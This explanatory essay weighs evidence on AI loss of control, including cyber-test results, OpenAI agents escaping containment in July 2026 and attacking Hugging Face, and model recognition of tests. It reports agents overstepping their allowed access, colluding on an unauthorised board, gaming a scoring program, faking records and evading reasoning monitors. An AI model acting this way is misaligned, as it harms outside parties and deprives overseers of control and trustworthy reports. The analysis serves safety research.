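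Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 65 per cent for three successes and from 26 to 88 per cent for six, so the improvement on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance. The first success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

The networks also leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start. The networks had no human defenders or defensive software, and the models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI says it therefore can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

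A hypothetical calculation shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose a model completes all 32 steps in 60 per cent of attempts when there are no defenders. If defenders are added and have a 5 per cent chance at each step of detecting and stopping the attack, the success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.95³², or about 12 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance per step, it falls only to about 43 per cent. An analyst who knows only the result without defenders can't tell which of these figures is closer to the real rate.

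Newer models are more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cyber skill, after the model found and combined flaws in a hardened operating system and broke out of a web browser's protections. This is OpenAI's judgement of its own model. Because the rating obliges the company to add safeguards, it has little reason to exaggerate the danger unless it also wants to advertise the model's ability.

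### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. OpenAI explains in its August technical report that it was testing the agents' hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

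OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out through flaws in a software service inside the test environment. They then used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally left public, gained control of some of the company's servers and downloaded private code.

OpenAI also brought in outside investigators. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, shared an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

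Many of these agents had tasks that OpenAI had not realised were impossible, and they started looking for ways to trick the program that scored them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, and METR thinks they did so mainly for clues about how the program worked. They had already found a way to produce the required answers, but in their recorded reasoning they assumed that the program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

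METR's investigators read the agents' recorded reasoning, in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, partly to help the other agents. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) report in late July that the models were not explicitly hacking and may not have considered their work cheating.

The attack therefore confirms the second and third premises in at least one case. Estimating a rate from it is much harder, because the result depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and at most about 6 per cent of them were on the message board. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. The agents also influenced each other, so the 700 attackers are closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones.

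METR's investigation also had limits. OpenAI set the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the published version, although METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI tools that they call "often-unreliable". They did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

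### Two other incidents

Anthropic and AISI also had incidents during cyber tests. Anthropic identified four cases in which its Claude models acted on the open internet. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it by mistake. These cases provide little evidence about the strength of containment, because the barrier was missing from the start.

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. In its *Incident Report*, AISI says it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled. Agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI's technical paper, which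 the software developer Simon Willison quotes, says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 15 per cent. This measured rate applies only to two of AISI's test challenges and one mixture of models, with some safety filters off. The rate would probably have been higher if the mixture had included more runs of Mythos 5.

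### How quickly people responded

OpenAI's report makes it possible to follow the response almost day by day:

- **Around 26 May:** An OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **5 July:** Staff discovered that agents had taken over the software service, and shut it down. Cyber tests resumed two days later.
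- **11–13 July:** Agents attacked Hugging Face, which cut off their access on the 13th.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- **19 July:** Another alarm went off at OpenAI.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests.
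- **21 July:** OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role publicly.
- **23–29 July:** OpenAI shut down the research model and its close relatives.

OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents nine days after it began and a week after it ended. Hugging Face's defenders helped end it. Luck may have helped too, because METR found that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running around the start of 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

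OpenAI's response still mattered, because the agents that gained extensive control over parts of its own research systems on 19 July might have gone further if staff had waited another week. OpenAI also cut the research environment's outside connections, removed the software service the agents had exploited and tightened monitoring.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In hindsight, OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. It also says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour. This last claim may be true, but it is the company's own judgement after the event.

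AISI was quicker, noticing its agents' behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. But neither case shows how quickly people would catch an AI that was trying to hide from them. In July, METR could read the agents' reasoning. It found faked records in about 7 per cent of transcripts, and its examples were small tests aimed at the scoring program. OpenAI has since found that Astra-class models can evade monitoring of their reasoning, although mostly when testers instruct them to, so the next investigation could be harder.

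The incidents provide even less evidence about governments. OpenAI could shut down its own models, so the incidents didn't test whether a government could have forced it to. Some rules already cover loss of control. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists a California law that requires developers to identify and report such incidents, and a European code of practice that requires them to assess the risk. These rules place duties on companies, but they don't show how quickly officials would act in an emergency, or whether China and the United States would cooperate.

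### The July attack and a game script

RAND wrote its Robot Insurgency scenario more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so the designers could not have fitted the scenario to what happened in it.

| | Robot Insurgency | The July 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|
| First response | Nobody knows who attacked | Hugging Face disclosed an attack before OpenAI knew its agents were involved |
| Time to identify AI agents as the attackers | A week | Nine days |
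| Harm | 26 people dead; vehicles, power and water systems attacked | Intrusion into company systems; private code copied |
| Location of the agents | Computer systems around the world | OpenAI's research computers, with some outside accounts used for storage |
| Goal | Unknown | To trick a test's scoring program |
| Ability to stop them | Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible | Hugging Face cut them off; OpenAI shut them down |

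The script was right that agents could attack without orders and that people would take days to work out who was responsible. Before July 2026, a sceptic could reasonably have dismissed both as science fiction. The similarity between a week and nine days is probably a coincidence, since RAND needed some gap between its two turns.

The differences are in the parts of the script that turn an incident into a catastrophe, such as the deaths and the worldwide spread. The games in RAND's loss-of-control study also finished before the attack. The attack can't confirm their premise that AGI has outpaced governance, because the agents were not AGI and their developer could still shut them down.

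### When a model recognises a test

A crew at the National Training Center knows that the lasers are harmless. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour in either direction.

Developers train models partly by rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad behaviour. If they penalise only the bad behaviour they catch, training can produce a model that behaves well only when there are signs of a grader. Tests would make that model look safer than it is. In the opposite case, a model behaves recklessly because it has concluded that nothing in the test is real. Anthropic's incidents may be an example, since the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation.

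Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1 per cent of the tasks it classifies as tests and 10 per cent of those it classifies as real work. If it classifies 80 per cent of tests correctly, it will break the rules in 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 per cent of tests. If it misclassifies 5 per cent of real tasks as tests, it will break the rules in about 9.6 per cent of real tasks. As with repeated games between language models, running more tests would not close this gap.

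Evaluators have difficulty disguising their tests. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite precautions. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so evaluators have to check how a model passed before they treat a pass as evidence of skill.

Test results can also conflict. AISI found in September that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, while OpenAI's own tests rated Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct because the tests covered different situations, but neither establishes which model would behave better in ordinary use. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the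 absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be considered alongside the findings on test recognition.

A better experiment would give a model the same task, randomly including or leaving out obvious signs of a test. If the model misbehaved equally often in both versions, evaluators would have less reason to worry that recognizing a test changed its behavior, though they could still miss a model that recognized the test in both.

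The 2026 incidents share this problem, because all three organisations' incidents happened during evaluations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were reasoning about their scores throughout. The incidents are therefore evidence of how models behave during tests, but not of how they behave in ordinary work such as helping an accountant.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

Researchers can also check a detailed scenario against events once its dates have passed. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI progress from 2025 to the arrival of superintelligence in 2027. Tabletop exercises helped inform the scenario. In February 2026, their organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which it updated in July.

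The authors could score 15 predictions numerically. They covered computing power, benchmark results, company finances and how much AI speeds up AI research. For example:

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the middle of the year | The best score was 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
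| A valuation of $500 billion in June | OpenAI had reached it by October |

The authors estimate that progress overall moved at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario. They calculated this by averaging the predictions by category. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. The authors prefer the 65 per cent figure because 7 of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which they consider less important. This is sensible, but an outsider who cared more about computing power could have given their predictions a higher score.

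Other scores are just as sensitive. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 66 per cent of the predicted pace according to the original graph, and at 104 per cent according to a corrected version. AI Futures Project explains that a METR trial led it to lower its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, the starting point of the forecast. The poor score on that prediction therefore partly reflects a change in the baseline.

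The authors graded their own predictions. They were fairly strict with the numerical ones but less so with the descriptive ones, which they marked with phrases such as "seems correct" and "fairly accurate". They admit that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. They also had trouble grading a prediction that there would be no more extreme incidents of chatbots misbehaving in public. In 2025 a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", but the prediction excluded behaviour that users had encouraged, and nobody could say exactly how much users had encouraged this.

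The mistakes in *AI 2027* look more ordinary beside other forecasts. Respondents to a separate survey expected a score of 88 per cent on the same coding test by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed such forecasts, found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. *AI 2027* also expected human-level AI before 2030, so its overestimate isn't surprising.

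None of the numerical predictions was about loss of control. A good score on them would support the scenario's timeline for the technology, but not its account of whether AI deceives its developers or how governments respond. One descriptive passage comes closer to these questions. In it, researchers catch a model hiding evidence of failure to get a better rating, though only in a few staged demonstrations. The agents in July 2026 tried to falsify their records for the same reason in a situation that nobody had staged.

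In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland says that vague predictions are more likely to be true, but that working through a story in detail gives people specific hypotheses to examine. A story with ten independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, has only an 11 per cent chance of coming true in full. Grading the steps separately is the right approach, as long as nobody treats success on the early steps as proof that the ending is right.

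### From incidents to catastrophe

The 2026 incidents showed that AI agents can attack outsiders without instructions, and that a leading company can fail to notice when they do. Forecasters also need to know how often this happens, which the incidents don't establish.

Researchers can't calculate how often incidents occur across the industry as a whole, because they have neither a count of incidents nor a count of the occasions on which one could have occurred. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically.

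Anthropic has come closest to such a count. It filtered a large body of test transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe. However, all four came from tests built by the same partner, with the same kind of faulty connection. Dividing four by 9.2 million would therefore mostly measure how rarely that fault occurs, not how Claude behaves when it does.

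Even reliable frequencies for the early premises would leave most of the uncertainty. Suppose an analyst had given each of the first three premises a 50 per cent chance, for a combined chance of 12.5 per cent. After July 2026 she treats all three as certain, which multiplies her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by eight. But she thinks the chance that people then fail to stop the AI could be anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, so her final estimate is still uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

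The premises also depend on one another. An AI skilled enough to escape a well-defended environment may also be better at hiding afterwards, so an analyst who multiplies separate averages could underestimate the danger. However, the agents in July ran with safeguards switched off, and OpenAI has since fixed some of the weaknesses they used. The rate in 2027 could be higher or lower than in 2026.

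Stix and colleagues rate loss-of-control events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard they are to stop, which is useful for describing how far an incident is from a catastrophe. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. The July attack looks like a deviation. Stix and colleagues argue that society will very probably face a serious loss-of-control threat eventually, but their argument is theoretical and they give no probabilities for particular scenarios.

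By October 2026, the evidence for each premise was as follows:

| Premise | What has been measured | What has not |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has the skill | Full takeover of a practice network in up to 6 of 10 attempts; one real intrusion by hundreds of agents | Success rates against a range of well-defended systems |
| It acts without authorisation | About 700 agents in one attack; 10 of 122 runs in AISI's test | The rate in ordinary use, when the model does not suspect a test |
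| Containment fails | Several escapes from OpenAI's closed environments between May and July 2026 | How often stronger barriers fail; whether anyone could contain an AI running outside its developer's computers |
| People respond too late | Nine days from attack to attribution at OpenAI; three days to detection at AISI | Response times against an AI that hides or resists shutdown |
| Governments fail to act | Some legal duties on companies | Whether officials could order a shutdown in time, or cooperate with a rival state |
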